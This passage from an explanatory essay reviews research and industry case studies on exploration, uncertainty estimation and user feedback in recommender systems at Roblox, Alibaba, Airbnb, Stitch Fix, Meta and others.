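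An optimistic prior wastes impressions instead. *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the thumbnails that advertise games on Roblox, a gaming platform. Beta(1, 1), a common default prior, has a mean of 50%, but few thumbnails come near that success rate. The system updates its distributions only every few hours, and until then a new thumbnail keeps its prior however badly it does. In the two-category shop, a new category with a Beta(1, 1) prior would beat shoes on 94% of visits until the first update.

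They solve this by choosing the prior so that a new item's draw beats the current best item's draw with a set probability ε. They fix the strength of the prior as a share of the best item's data, then solve a quadratic equation for the prior's mean. The shop can use a simpler version with a Beta(1, β) prior. A draw from this prior exceeds 6% with probability 0.94^β, so β = 37 gives a new category about 10% of visits.

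In a 20-day live test, Zhao and colleagues compared ε = 3% and ε = 10% with the existing system, which discarded all past data and restarted from Beta(1, 1) whenever a developer added a thumbnail. The share of impressions that went to thumbnails other than the eventual winner fell from 64.1% to 52.1% with ε = 3% and 50.6% with ε = 10%. The share of impressions that led to a sufficiently long play session rose by about 0.2% in both cases. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the prior, because some of the gain must come from keeping the old data.

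New thumbnails became the winner about 72% of the time at both the 3% and 10% settings, so 3% was apparently enough to find the good ones. Roblox launched the 10% version partly because developers could hardly see a 3% share on their dashboards and thought the system was neglecting their new thumbnails.

### Uncertainty in deep models

With two categories, these algorithms need only a table of clicks and impressions. But large recommenders use deep neural networks, which predict a click rate from thousands of details about the shopper, the item and the situation. An ordinary network returns only the prediction, so a 3% click rate based on ten similar impressions looks the same as one based on 10,000, and the system has no basis for choosing which prediction to test.

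Du and colleagues added a measure of uncertainty to Alibaba's advertising model with a method called DUAL. The network first reduces each combination of shopper, advertisement and situation, *x*, to a short list of numbers, φ(x). A Gaussian process then replaces the network's usual last step. This is a probability distribution over functions, and here it covers the possible functions from φ(x) to the click rate. It assumes that inputs with similar lists have similar click rates, with a covariance of

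k(x, x′) = a² exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² / 2l²),

where *a* sets how much click rates can vary and *l* sets how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Near many past impressions, the process gives a narrow range of plausible click rates. Far from them, the range is wide. Comparing each new input with every past impression would take far too long, so DUAL summarises the data with a small set of learned reference points, 200 in one of the experiments.

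The result is a mean μ and a variance Σ for each prediction, on the log-odds scale. Du and colleagues tried both algorithms with these values. The UCB version converts μ + κ√Σ to a click rate, multiplies it by the advertiser's bid, and ranks advertisements by the product. The Thompson version does the same with a value drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance Σ.

For example, suppose bids are equal and the model predicts a click rate of 6% for shoes, with no uncertainty, and 3% for cookware. If √Σ for cookware is 0.8, its UCB score with κ = 1 is 6.4%, which ranks it above shoes, and a Thompson draw ranks it above shoes 18% of the time. If √Σ is 0.1, its UCB score is only 3.3%, and a Thompson draw practically never ranks it above shoes.

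Du and colleagues tested the method on a Yahoo news log with randomly displayed articles. The Thompson version got 30.7% more clicks than a greedy network and 10.0% more than one that sometimes chose at random. It clearly beat the UCB version too. They suggest that UCB did worse because it makes no random choices, so it keeps exploring the same few items between model updates. Thompson sampling spreads its exploration more widely.

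In the two-week live test in October 2020, the Thompson version earned 8.0% more revenue than Alibaba's existing method. Exploration may not explain the whole increase, because DUAL also predicted clicks slightly better than ordinary networks when trained on the same fixed data. Still, the increase is large for a system of that size. Alibaba used the method for the main traffic in an important part of Taobao during that year's Double 11 shopping festival.

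The uncertainty estimate depends on how well the network describes people. In the film example, the model describes both viewers with the same numbers. A Gaussian process built on those numbers would count evidence about one viewer as evidence about the other, so it could assign low uncertainty to a prediction that is wrong for one of them.

### What a response would teach the model

Uncertainty alone doesn't show whether a response would be useful. Wu and colleagues argue that an exploratory impression is worth more if the response would change the model's predictions. Their method, AGE, simulates the change before showing the item:

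1. Predict the click rate as usual, *f(h)*, where *h* is the list of numbers that represents the shopper and item.
2. Estimate the uncertainty δ by switching off some of the network's neurons at random and measuring how far the prediction moves. This technique is called Monte Carlo dropout.
3. Find the direction *g* in which a small change to *h* would raise the prediction fastest.
4. Move *h* in that direction and predict again, which gives the ranking score f(h + λδg).

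The constant λ controls how much the system explores. For small steps, the score changes by about λ × δ × the steepness of *f*, so an item gets a large boost only if its prediction is both uncertain and sensitive to new data.

AGE's gate limits the boost to cases where the predicted click rate is above the item's average across shoppers, so AGE doesn't explore an item with shoppers predicted to be less interested in it than average. On the Yahoo log, removing the gate reduced clicks by 5.4% for the Thompson version of AGE and by 19.9% for the UCB version.

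AGE with Thompson sampling got 28.0% more clicks on that log than a network without exploration. In the same comparison, a Gaussian process method based on DUAL gained 12.6%, far less than the 30.7% that Du and colleagues reported on the same data. The two teams used different networks, so the size of these offline gains depends a good deal on the implementation.

The live test, in April 2021, is more informative. It ran for over a month and used four groups of Alibaba users. The first group saw exploratory advertisements and the second did not. The third and fourth groups also saw none, but the model choosing advertisements for the third was trained on data from the first group, and the model for the fourth was trained on data from the second. Wu and colleagues compared only the third and fourth groups, so any difference came from the data that exploration had collected.

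| Source of the extra training data | Click rate | Impressions of explored items | Predicted clicks ÷ actual clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exploration | baseline | baseline | 1.20 |
| UCB with five networks | −3.1% | +0.2% | 1.19 |
| Thompson sampling with five networks | +1.2% | +1.2% | 1.16 |
| AGE | +6.4% | +3.0% | 1.10 |

With AGE's data, the model overestimated clicks by 10% instead of 20%, and a measure of advertisers' willingness to renew their contracts rose by 5.5%. This is good evidence that the ordinary log lacked information that would improve the model. But the test leaves out the losses from exploration in the group that supplied the data, so it doesn't show the net benefit.

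Neither Alibaba test compared uncertainty-guided exploration with an equal amount of random exploration. Hartman and Kopič (2022) made this comparison in *Exploration with Model Uncertainty at Extreme Scale in Real-Time Bidding* at Zemanta, a company that buys advertising space in auctions. Zemanta's model learns only from the impressions the company wins, so Zemanta explored by bidding more. It raised bids in one group where the model's uncertainty, estimated with dropout, was high, and in another group at random, with increases drawn from the same distribution. Each group's model trained only on that group's data, as in Alibaba's sample isolation.

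| Change from no exploration | Guided by uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +5.0% | +3.2% |
| Click rate | +9.6% | −2.3% |
| Prediction error (log loss) | −0.26% | +0.8% |

Guided exploration did better on every measure, and random exploration made the model's predicted click rates less accurate. The test lasted several days, with hundreds of millions of impressions per group. But it explored websites and other features of the advertising space, with the details of the advertisements masked, so it is only indirect evidence about finding a shopper's missed interests.

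### Mixing in new items

A shop can also explore without estimating uncertainty. *Building a Scalable, Effective, and Steerable Search and Ranking Platform* (Celikik, Kurennoy and colleagues, 2024) describes how Zalando, a large European fashion shop, does this. The system keeps its usual recommendations above position *k*. From position *k* down, each place gets a new item with probability ε, and otherwise the next item from the usual ranking. The system draws the new items at random, giving more weight to those that seem relevant based on their content.

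With *k* = 7 and ε = 5%, for example, a page of 84 items would contain about four new ones, and none in the first six places. This protects the most valuable part of the page, but the shop has to allow for position bias when new items aren't clicked. The rule also covers only items that count as new, so it wouldn't bring back cookware that had been in the catalogue for years.

Zalando did not test the rule separately. An earlier update had improved engagement but cut the promotion of new items by 19.5%. The engineers then added a new ranking model together with the layer that contains this rule, and promotion of new items rose by 46.3% and engagement by 4.0%. The ranking model could account for much of both increases.

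### The risk of irrelevant recommendations

Xu and colleagues consider exploration riskier in online retail than in most fields, because irrelevant recommendations can drive shoppers away. They therefore explore only among options that already look good. Walmart had several complete recommenders that performed similarly in offline tests, and wanted to learn which worked best for which customers. Any of them was safe to launch, so customers still got a reasonable page during the exploratory phase.

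A shop can also reduce the number of exploratory pages by choosing the most informative ones. If two recommenders would show the same products, trying both equally often gives the shop the same information twice, so it can halve the traffic to each. A recommender that is the only one to show certain products should get more traffic.

These precautions conflict with the purpose of exploration when a model has badly misjudged someone. A shopper whom the model considers uninterested in cookware is the most likely to find it irrelevant if the model is right, but also has the most to gain from seeing it if the model is wrong. Thompson sampling with a suitable prior limits the damage to a few dozen impressions for a group, but even that may be too many for one shopper.

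### Immediate costs and delayed gains

Airbnb tried exploration and then found an alternative. In *Improving Deep Learning For Airbnb Search*, Haldar, Ramanathan and colleagues (2020) measured ranking quality by how near the top of the results the model put the listings that guests booked. Quality was 6% lower for bookings of new listings than for established ones. The model relied heavily on records of past bookings, clicks and reviews, which new listings don't have.

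The engineers first gave new listings a boost in the ranking. With the boost tuned to keep total bookings the same, new listings got 8.5% more first-page impressions. But the engineers couldn't agree on how large the boost should be. They could accurately measure the immediate loss of relevance, but not the later benefit of having more good listings. The best amount of exploration also varied with supply and demand, which depend on place, season and group size, so setting the boost properly would have required thousands of local parameters.

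So the engineers replaced the boost with an estimate of the missing records. For a new listing that sleeps two, the system averages the recent bookings of nearby listings that also sleep two, and does the same for the other missing figures. To check the method, they hid the real records of established listings, filled in estimates and measured how far the listings moved in the ranking. The error was 42% lower than with the default values they had used. In a live test, bookings of new listings rose by 14% and total bookings by 0.38%.

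This works much like choosing a better prior. The listing starts with a realistic estimate, and the normal ranking then gives it enough impressions to build its own record. The method helps less if the listing is much better than its neighbours, because the first estimate will be too low. It also adds only missing information about places and doesn't correct mistakes about guests.

In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the delayed benefit that Airbnb couldn't, using a short-video platform with billions of users. They reasoned that exploration could help users in the long run by giving the system more good videos to recommend. To keep videos discovered in one experimental group from reaching the other, they divided the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users saw only 5% of the videos.

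In the exploring group, the system reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. A video lost this help once it had received a set number of positive responses, and Su and colleagues then counted how many videos went on to succeed without it:

| Positive responses after the help ended | Period | More videos than without exploration |
|---|---|---|
| over 100 | 7 days | 119% |
| over 1,000 | 7 days | 59% |
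| over 10,000 | 3 months | 48% |
| over 1 million | 3 months | 51% |
| over 10 million | 3 months | 54% |

The increase of about 50% held even for the most popular videos, so exploration did more than give weak videos a brief audience. The gap in the seven-day counts also widened over time because creators in the exploring group produced more videos that did well.

A four-week experiment then tested whether the number of available videos affects people's satisfaction. For some users, the system hid a random share of all videos, chosen separately for each person. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss was larger when more videos were hidden and grew over time. Su and colleagues infer that adding videos through exploration would have the opposite effect. That is plausible but not certain, since losing videos may reduce satisfaction more than gaining the same number raises it.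 They also acknowledge that the benefit could level off.

They also ran a six-week test of a method related to DUAL. The method applies Bayesian linear regression to the network's last layer and ranks videos by Thompson sampling. The number of different topics a user responded to positively rose by 1.25%, and the number of satisfied daily users increased steadily. This is closer to evidence that exploration finds missed interests, although some of those interests could have been new rather than missed.

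In the same study, the uncertainty estimates were higher for new and less popular videos, as they should be, but hardly differed between heavy and light users of the platform. Exploration guided by these estimates would therefore favour videos that the model had little data on, but do much less to favour people it had little data on.

### Varied shoppers

Bastani and colleagues proved that greedy recommendation can, in theory, correct itself without deliberate exploration if shoppers differ enough. Alibaba's shoppers vary widely, and its model uses detailed information about them. Yet the same kind of model overestimated clicks by 20% without exploration data and by 10% with AGE's data, so this natural variety had not made exploration redundant. A shop with fewer products and good features might get a different result, and could check by running a similar comparison before committing to a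 permanent exploration programme.

### Finding the right people for an item

*Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to look for the best people for each new item on a Google short-video service, whereas most recommenders look for the best items for each person. A new video may rank only fifth for everyone who would love it but first for someone who will just tolerate it. If the system shows it to that person, the video gets a poor record and may never reach the people who would love it.

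Their filter applies after the normal ranking. It removes a new video from a person's list if

predicted satisfaction for this person < μ − 2σ,

where μ is the video's average satisfaction rate and σ is the standard deviation of that estimate, both from a Beta distribution like those in Thompson sampling. With a Beta(1, 1) prior and a video that has satisfied 30% of its viewers so far, the threshold changes as follows:

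| Impressions | μ | σ | The filter removes the video below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 13% | 7% |
| 100 | 30% | 4.5% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 1.4% | 27% |

The filter lets almost anyone see the video at first and becomes stricter as evidence builds up. In the live test, the service used 20% fewer exploratory impressions, people were more satisfied with the new videos they saw, and the number of videos available for recommendation grew by 10%.

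Like AGE's gate, the filter reduces unwanted recommendations during exploration by relying on the model's estimate of each person's interests. This suits a service whose main problem is handling new items. But it can make errors about people last longer, because if the model wrongly predicts that someone is uninterested in cookery videos, that person will see fewer new ones.

### Interests proposed by language models

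DUAL, AGE and the method of Su and colleagues all act when the system ranks its candidates, so they can't explore items that earlier stages have discarded. Some recent systems use language models in those earlier stages to suggest topics that a person might like. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes one on a short-video platform. A language model receives two groups of videos that reflect a person's past interests and proposes a different group to try.

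The paper compares this with two bandit methods already in use on the platform. Those methods aim to explore, but they learn from how people have moved between topics under the existing system, so they remain subject to the feedback loop. A language model has also learned from text outside the platform, so it can connect two interests even if no recommendation has linked them. The paper reports better and more novel recommendations in live tests. The system still depends partly on past recommendations, because the engineers also adjusted its suggestions to fit users' feedback.

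*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) reports a test that ran for more than 30 days on a video platform with billions of users. A small version of Google's Gemini model summarised each person's known interests and suggested new ones to explore. The number of topics people engaged with rose by 0.04% and the number of users with several lasting topics rose by 0.03%, which are very small effects even on a platform of that size.

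One reason may be that the ordinary ranking model still filtered the suggestions. Videos from the exploratory interests got 40.91% fewer impressions than videos from the known ones, but people were 13.6% more likely to watch them when they appeared. The ranking model may have underrated the unfamiliar topics, as one would expect from a feedback loop. It may also have let through only the best of the exploratory videos, which would raise their average watch rate even if its scores were fair. Showing a random sample of the rejected videos would help distinguish the two explanations.

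## Asking shoppers what they like

Random display and guided exploration both use places on the page that could have gone to items the shopper was more likely to want. A shop can avoid this by asking shoppers what they like, separately from the normal display. In the two-category shop, a question about cookware could reveal the model's mistake without taking any impressions away from shoes.

### Style Shuffle

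Stitch Fix, whose model overrated shorts in winter, used to learn slowly about each client. New clients fill in a survey of more than 80 questions, but after that the company relied mainly on what they kept, returned and commented on. Each client received at most 12 shipments of five items a year, so this feedback covered no more than 60 items.

In March 2018 the company launched a game called Style Shuffle to collect more data. Quartz's *How exactly Stitch Fix’s “Tinder for clothes” learns your style* describes how it works. The app shows an item or outfit with the question "Is this your style?", and the client gives it a thumbs up or down. Items come in batches of about ten, and clients can rate only a few batches a day. At three batches a day, a client would rate about 60 items in two days.

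Some items are almost certain to get a thumbs up, judging by the client's profile and earlier ratings. Chris Moody, the data scientist who built the prototype, calls these "candy" because they keep people playing. Other items are "medicine", which the company includes to learn about that client or about its clients in general. Medicine is a form of exploration, but if the guess is bad, the client only has to tap the screen.

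The game also avoids two problems with ordinary logs. Stitch Fix can ask any client about shorts, but its shipping records cover only clients whose stylists chose to send them shorts. And the client answers before the next item appears, so the company doesn't have to guess what a missing click means.

An algorithm called Latent Style uses the ratings to place every client and every item on a map. If the same people tend to like beaded necklaces and chunky necklaces, the two end up close together without anyone sorting the items by hand.

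The two-number model that showed how one misleading click can spread also illustrates such a map. Say a new client starts at (0, 0), and the items have these positions:

| Item | Position | Predicted score after a thumbs up for beaded necklaces | After a thumbs down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaded necklace | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.41 | −0.41 |
| Chunky necklace | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| Pencil skirt | (−0.1, 0.9) | 0 | 0 |

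A thumbs up counts as 1 and a thumbs down as −1. With a step size of 0.5, a thumbs up moves the client to (0.45, 0.05), and a thumbs down moves the client just as far in the opposite direction. Either answer changes the prediction for chunky necklaces, which the client hasn't rated. The game has to include a separate question about pencil skirts because neither answer provides any information about them.

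Stitch Fix combines the ratings with records of what clients kept and returned. If a client hates a turquoise necklace that arrived in a shipment, and people with similar reactions also disliked the purple version, the system can avoid recommending the purple one. These shared patterns also help it predict what clients who have never played will like.

By about 2019, more than 75% of Stitch Fix's 3 million active clients had played Style Shuffle, giving over a billion ratings. *10 Billion Interactions (and counting!) on Style Shuffle* (2022) reports that the total reached 10 billion on 3 August 2022, with about 4.5 million new interactions a day. The average since launch was about 6.2 million a day, so clients were apparently playing less by then.

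These figures don't show how much the game improves recommendations. Quartz writes that the ratings have made customers spend more per shipment, including customers who haven't played, but describes no study behind the claim. Stitch Fix reports that players are more satisfied with their shipments than other clients. But keen clients are probably more likely to play, and they might have been more satisfied anyway. The comparison could also understate the benefit, because players' ratings improve the recommendations for everyone else. To measure the effect, the company would have to compare recommendations made with and without the ratings for randomly chosen clients.

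### Who chooses the questions

If the model chooses the questions, they may never reveal its mistakes. A game that showed only items the model predicts the client will like would have the same problem as greedy recommendation. Choosing items the model is uncertain about is better, but it can still miss mistakes in the model's confident predictions. Stitch Fix's staff build some batches around themes, such as dresses or edgy clothing, so the questions depend less on what the model already predicts for each client.

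Written comments let clients raise subjects that nobody asked about. In *Your Opinion Matters*, Sohrabi, Szefer and Whedon explain how Stitch Fix extracts likes and dislikes from these comments. Stylists wrote roughly 10,000 examples, which the engineers used to adapt OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In one comment, a client loved a skirt but rejected it because it had no pockets. A simple word count would label the skirt as having pockets, while a language model can recognise that it lacks them.

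The system then makes items with disliked features less likely to appear among a stylist's options. This could start a new loop, because if the system misclassifies a comment or the client's taste changes, the stylist is less likely to see the items that might have prompted a correction. Stylists can override the system, for example when a client who dislikes dresses asks for one for a wedding. At the time of the post, Stitch Fix was still testing whether the change made clients more satisfied.

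### When people don't answer

The people who answer a survey may differ from those who don't. For example, a shop might ask 1,000 shoppers whether they like cookware. If 20% of the 300 who like it answer, but only 5% of the other 700 answer, the shop gets 60 yeses and 35 noes. It would conclude that 63% of shoppers like cookware, when the true share is 30%.

Inverse propensity weighting would correct this by dividing each count by its response rate, which gives 60/0.2 = 300 and 35/0.05 = 700. The shop would need to know both rates to do this. It could estimate them if they depended on something in its records, such as age or past purchases, but here they depend on the taste the shop is asking about.

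A shop also shouldn't treat a lack of response as dislike. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022) argue in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems* that a recommender must distinguish at least three states: satisfied, indifferent and dissatisfied. People ignore most of what they see, so strong approval and strong disapproval are both rare. In a simulation, a method that recognised only two states mixed the two up and alternated between pleasing people and annoying them.

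Robinson, Tax and colleagues (2023), in *Active learning with biased non-response to label requests*, study active learning when some questions get no answer. In active learning, an algorithm selects the questions whose answers, or labels, are expected to improve the model most. Missing answers leave less data to train on, and if some kinds of question go unanswered more often than others, they also leave the data unbalanced. The model's predictions then stay uncertain in the areas where answers are missing, so the algorithm keeps selecting questions from those areas. In the worst case, these areas take up every question the algorithm can send, and Robinson and colleagues compare them to black holes.

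In the simulations, 30% of requests got an answer. When answers were missing at random, the model generally kept improving, though often more slowly. When the missing answers were concentrated in one part of the data, the model often stopped improving or got worse.

Their correction scores each question by

value of the answer × probability of getting one.

For example, a question with a value of 1 and a 1% chance of an answer scores 0.01, while one with a value of 0.3 and a 50% chance scores 0.15, so the model shows the second question first. Because each chance is an estimate, the method uses the upper end of its plausible range, as UCB does for click rates. If the first question's chance could plausibly be as high as 40%, its score rises to 0.4 and the model shows it first.

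This helped in most of the simulations but made results worse in one, where the model focused on the part of the data where answers were common and learned a rule that didn't fit the rest.

Robinson and colleagues also tested the method on Taobao logs from 6 to 13 July 2017, which cover 1.1 million users. The model had to predict whether a shopper who clicked on a product would buy it. It started with 50 random records and requested 5,000 more in each of 25 rounds, from a pool of 12.3 million. The log determined which requests got an answer. An impression without a click counted as non-response, because only people who click can give an answer.

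Over 100 repetitions, the correction improved the model's ROC-AUC by up to 10% compared with uncorrected active learning. ROC-AUC measures how reliably the model ranks buyers above non-buyers. The gain was smaller when the estimates of who would click were less accurate. Simply letting the model repeat unanswered requests made very little difference.

The test replayed old logs, so no shopper saw a new recommendation. It also measured accuracy only on products that people had clicked. The correction may therefore do little for shoppers who rarely respond. It could also make mistakes about them last longer, because it directs questions to other shoppers.

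### Unequal comparisons

A shop can also ask people which of two items they prefer. Nobody can compare everything, and popular items usually come up more often than obscure ones. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, propose a correction for this. Their model gives person *i* a score u(i, j) for each item *j*, based on the item's features and on patterns shared with other customers. The probability that the person prefers *j* to *k* depends on the gap between the two scores, through the same formula that Jiang and colleagues used for clicks:

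1 / (1 + e^(−(u(i, j) − u(i, k)))).

The model also assigns each item a probability π of being available for comparison. It assumes that the chance of both items being available is π(j) × π(k), and weights each comparison by the inverse of that product. With 1,000 people, the weights work like this:

| Pair | Availability of each item | Expected comparisons | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
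| Two popular wines | 90% | 810 | 1.23 | 1,000 |
| Two obscure wines | 10% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

The weights make both pairs count equally. Otherwise, the popular pair would largely determine what the model learns about features such as region and price. The result for the obscure pair is still based on only ten comparisons.

Chen, Fuh and Tsai tested the method on purchases by 23,721 customers of a Taiwanese online wine retailer. They assumed that customers preferred the categories of wine they had bought to those they hadn't, rather than asking anyone for a ranking. They then recommended ten categories that each customer hadn't bought before. On average, these included 9.1% of the new categories the customer went on to buy, compared with 7.6% for a list of the most popular categories. The comparison doesn't include the same model without weights, so it doesn't show how much the correction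 contributed.

The purchase data may also include customers who skipped a category without ever seeing it, and weighting can't correct for this because they made no comparison. Each item's probability is also the same for everyone, while a recommender shows different items to different people. Style Shuffle's ratings would suit the method better, because the company knows which items each client has rated and can treat each liked item as preferred to each disliked one.

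### When answers and behaviour disagree

Some Stitch Fix clients say they like classic clothes but give classic styles a thumbs down. Cathy Polinsky, the company's chief technology officer at the time, told Quartz that what they call classic may be refined or edgy. Asking shoppers to rate pictures avoids this confusion over words, but someone who likes the look of a dress may not need it or be willing to pay for it.

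Behaviour can be misleading too. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) finds that people in the KuaiRand data sometimes flagged a video as unwanted after watching it for a long time. A model trained only on watch time would count those videos as successes.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta feature on Instagram and Facebook that lists a person's inferred interests and lets them add or remove entries. In a review, 393 users judged about 88.5% of 7,261 listed interests accurate. They rejected interests because they had viewed the content without being interested in it (41% of rejections), because the interest had passed (29%), or because they had no personal interest (21%).

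If those shares apply to the whole review, about 7% of the listed interests were spurious. The review can't show how many interests the system had missed. In a separate test, people confirmed suggested interests and added missing ones. The first ten interests that Meta's model generated were 81% accurate but covered only 29% of people's lists, partly because only ten were counted.

### "Not interested" buttons

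Many services let people mark an item as "Not interested". The button appears only on items the system has shown, so it can correct an overestimated interest but can't reveal a missed one. A shopper who sees only running shoes can reject them but can't use the button to ask for cookware.

Studies differ on how well such controls work on YouTube. Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, based on data from 22,722 volunteers, concluded that they were largely ineffective. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) found that "Not interested" was the most effective method tested for clearing a topic from the homepage, but no method significantly reduced the topic in the recommendations beside videos. Nearly half of the people surveyed didn't know about the button. Weak results can also discourage people from giving feedback. One participant in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*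 (2025) used the button less because somewhat related content kept appearing.

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested TikTok with accounts controlled by software. They taught an account to watch videos on one topic, then copied its viewing history to new accounts that behaved differently. In the first test, two accounts followed each of these rules for 200 videos:

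| Response to cooking videos | Share of cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Keep watching them | 30.5% |
| Skip them | 16% |
| Mark them "Not interested" | 4.75% |

The button worked much better than skipping. Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 experiments on cooking, fitness and sports betting, in which some accounts rejected a topic for 200 videos and then started watching it again. They counted a relapse if an account saw significantly more of the topic than one that was still rejecting it. Accounts relapsed in 11 of the 15 experiments when they had rejected the topic by skipping, and in five when they had used the button.

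A relapse isn't necessarily a mistake, because watching the videos again may reflect a real interest. But someone trying to give up betting may want the earlier request to remain in effect. Real users also have more varied interests than these accounts and reject videos less consistently.

### Stated interests and written requests

Letting people name an interest can correct an underestimate, provided the rest of the system acts on it. On the day that Instagram users added interests through CLEAR, they received a matching video for 79.6% of those interests on average, counting only people who went on to watch more than ten videos. In a randomised experiment, Meta's engineers removed the parts of the system that respond to these additions:

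| Part removed, in order | Fall in the share of new interests with a matching video that day |
|---|---|
| Extra weight in the ranking | 8.7 percentage points |
| Reserved places near the top | 11.1 points |
| A dedicated search for matching videos | 13.7 points |
| All of them | 33.5 points |

The ordinary recommender would still have served many of the new interests by chance, but would have missed many others. People's responses to the added videos enter the normal log, so the model can learn from them. The experiment measured delivery, but not whether the model's later predictions improved.

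People liked 11.55% of the matching videos, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations, but they skipped the matching videos more often and watched them for 10% less time. A model trained on watch time could infer that the stated interest wasn't real. CLEAR therefore stores people's choices separately and gives them precedence over anything the model infers later.

Other systems balance a request against the model's existing estimate. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe a system at Meta that accepts typed, spoken and one-tap requests. It ranks posts by

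α × match with the request + (1 − α) × predicted engagement.

Suppose a cookery post has a match of 0.9 and a predicted engagement of 0.1, while a running post has a match of 0 and a predicted engagement of 0.6. The cookery post ranks higher only if α is above about 0.36. Below that, the model's old estimate outweighs what the person has just asked for. Xu, Qi and colleagues report that the system improved relevance and user sentiment in live tests.

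Alibaba has tried letting shoppers write requests in a shopping feed. *Interactive Recommendation Agent with Active User Commands* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that applies firm conditions, such as a maximum price, as filters and uses looser wishes to adjust the ranking. In a three-month live test, the variety of categories shoppers clicked on rose by 1.44%, the value of sales rose by 1.40% and negative feedback fell by 0.71%. The greater variety could mean that some requests revealed interests the model had missed. But about 57% of the requests were negative, and a request to stop showing something doesn't reveal what else the shopper would like.
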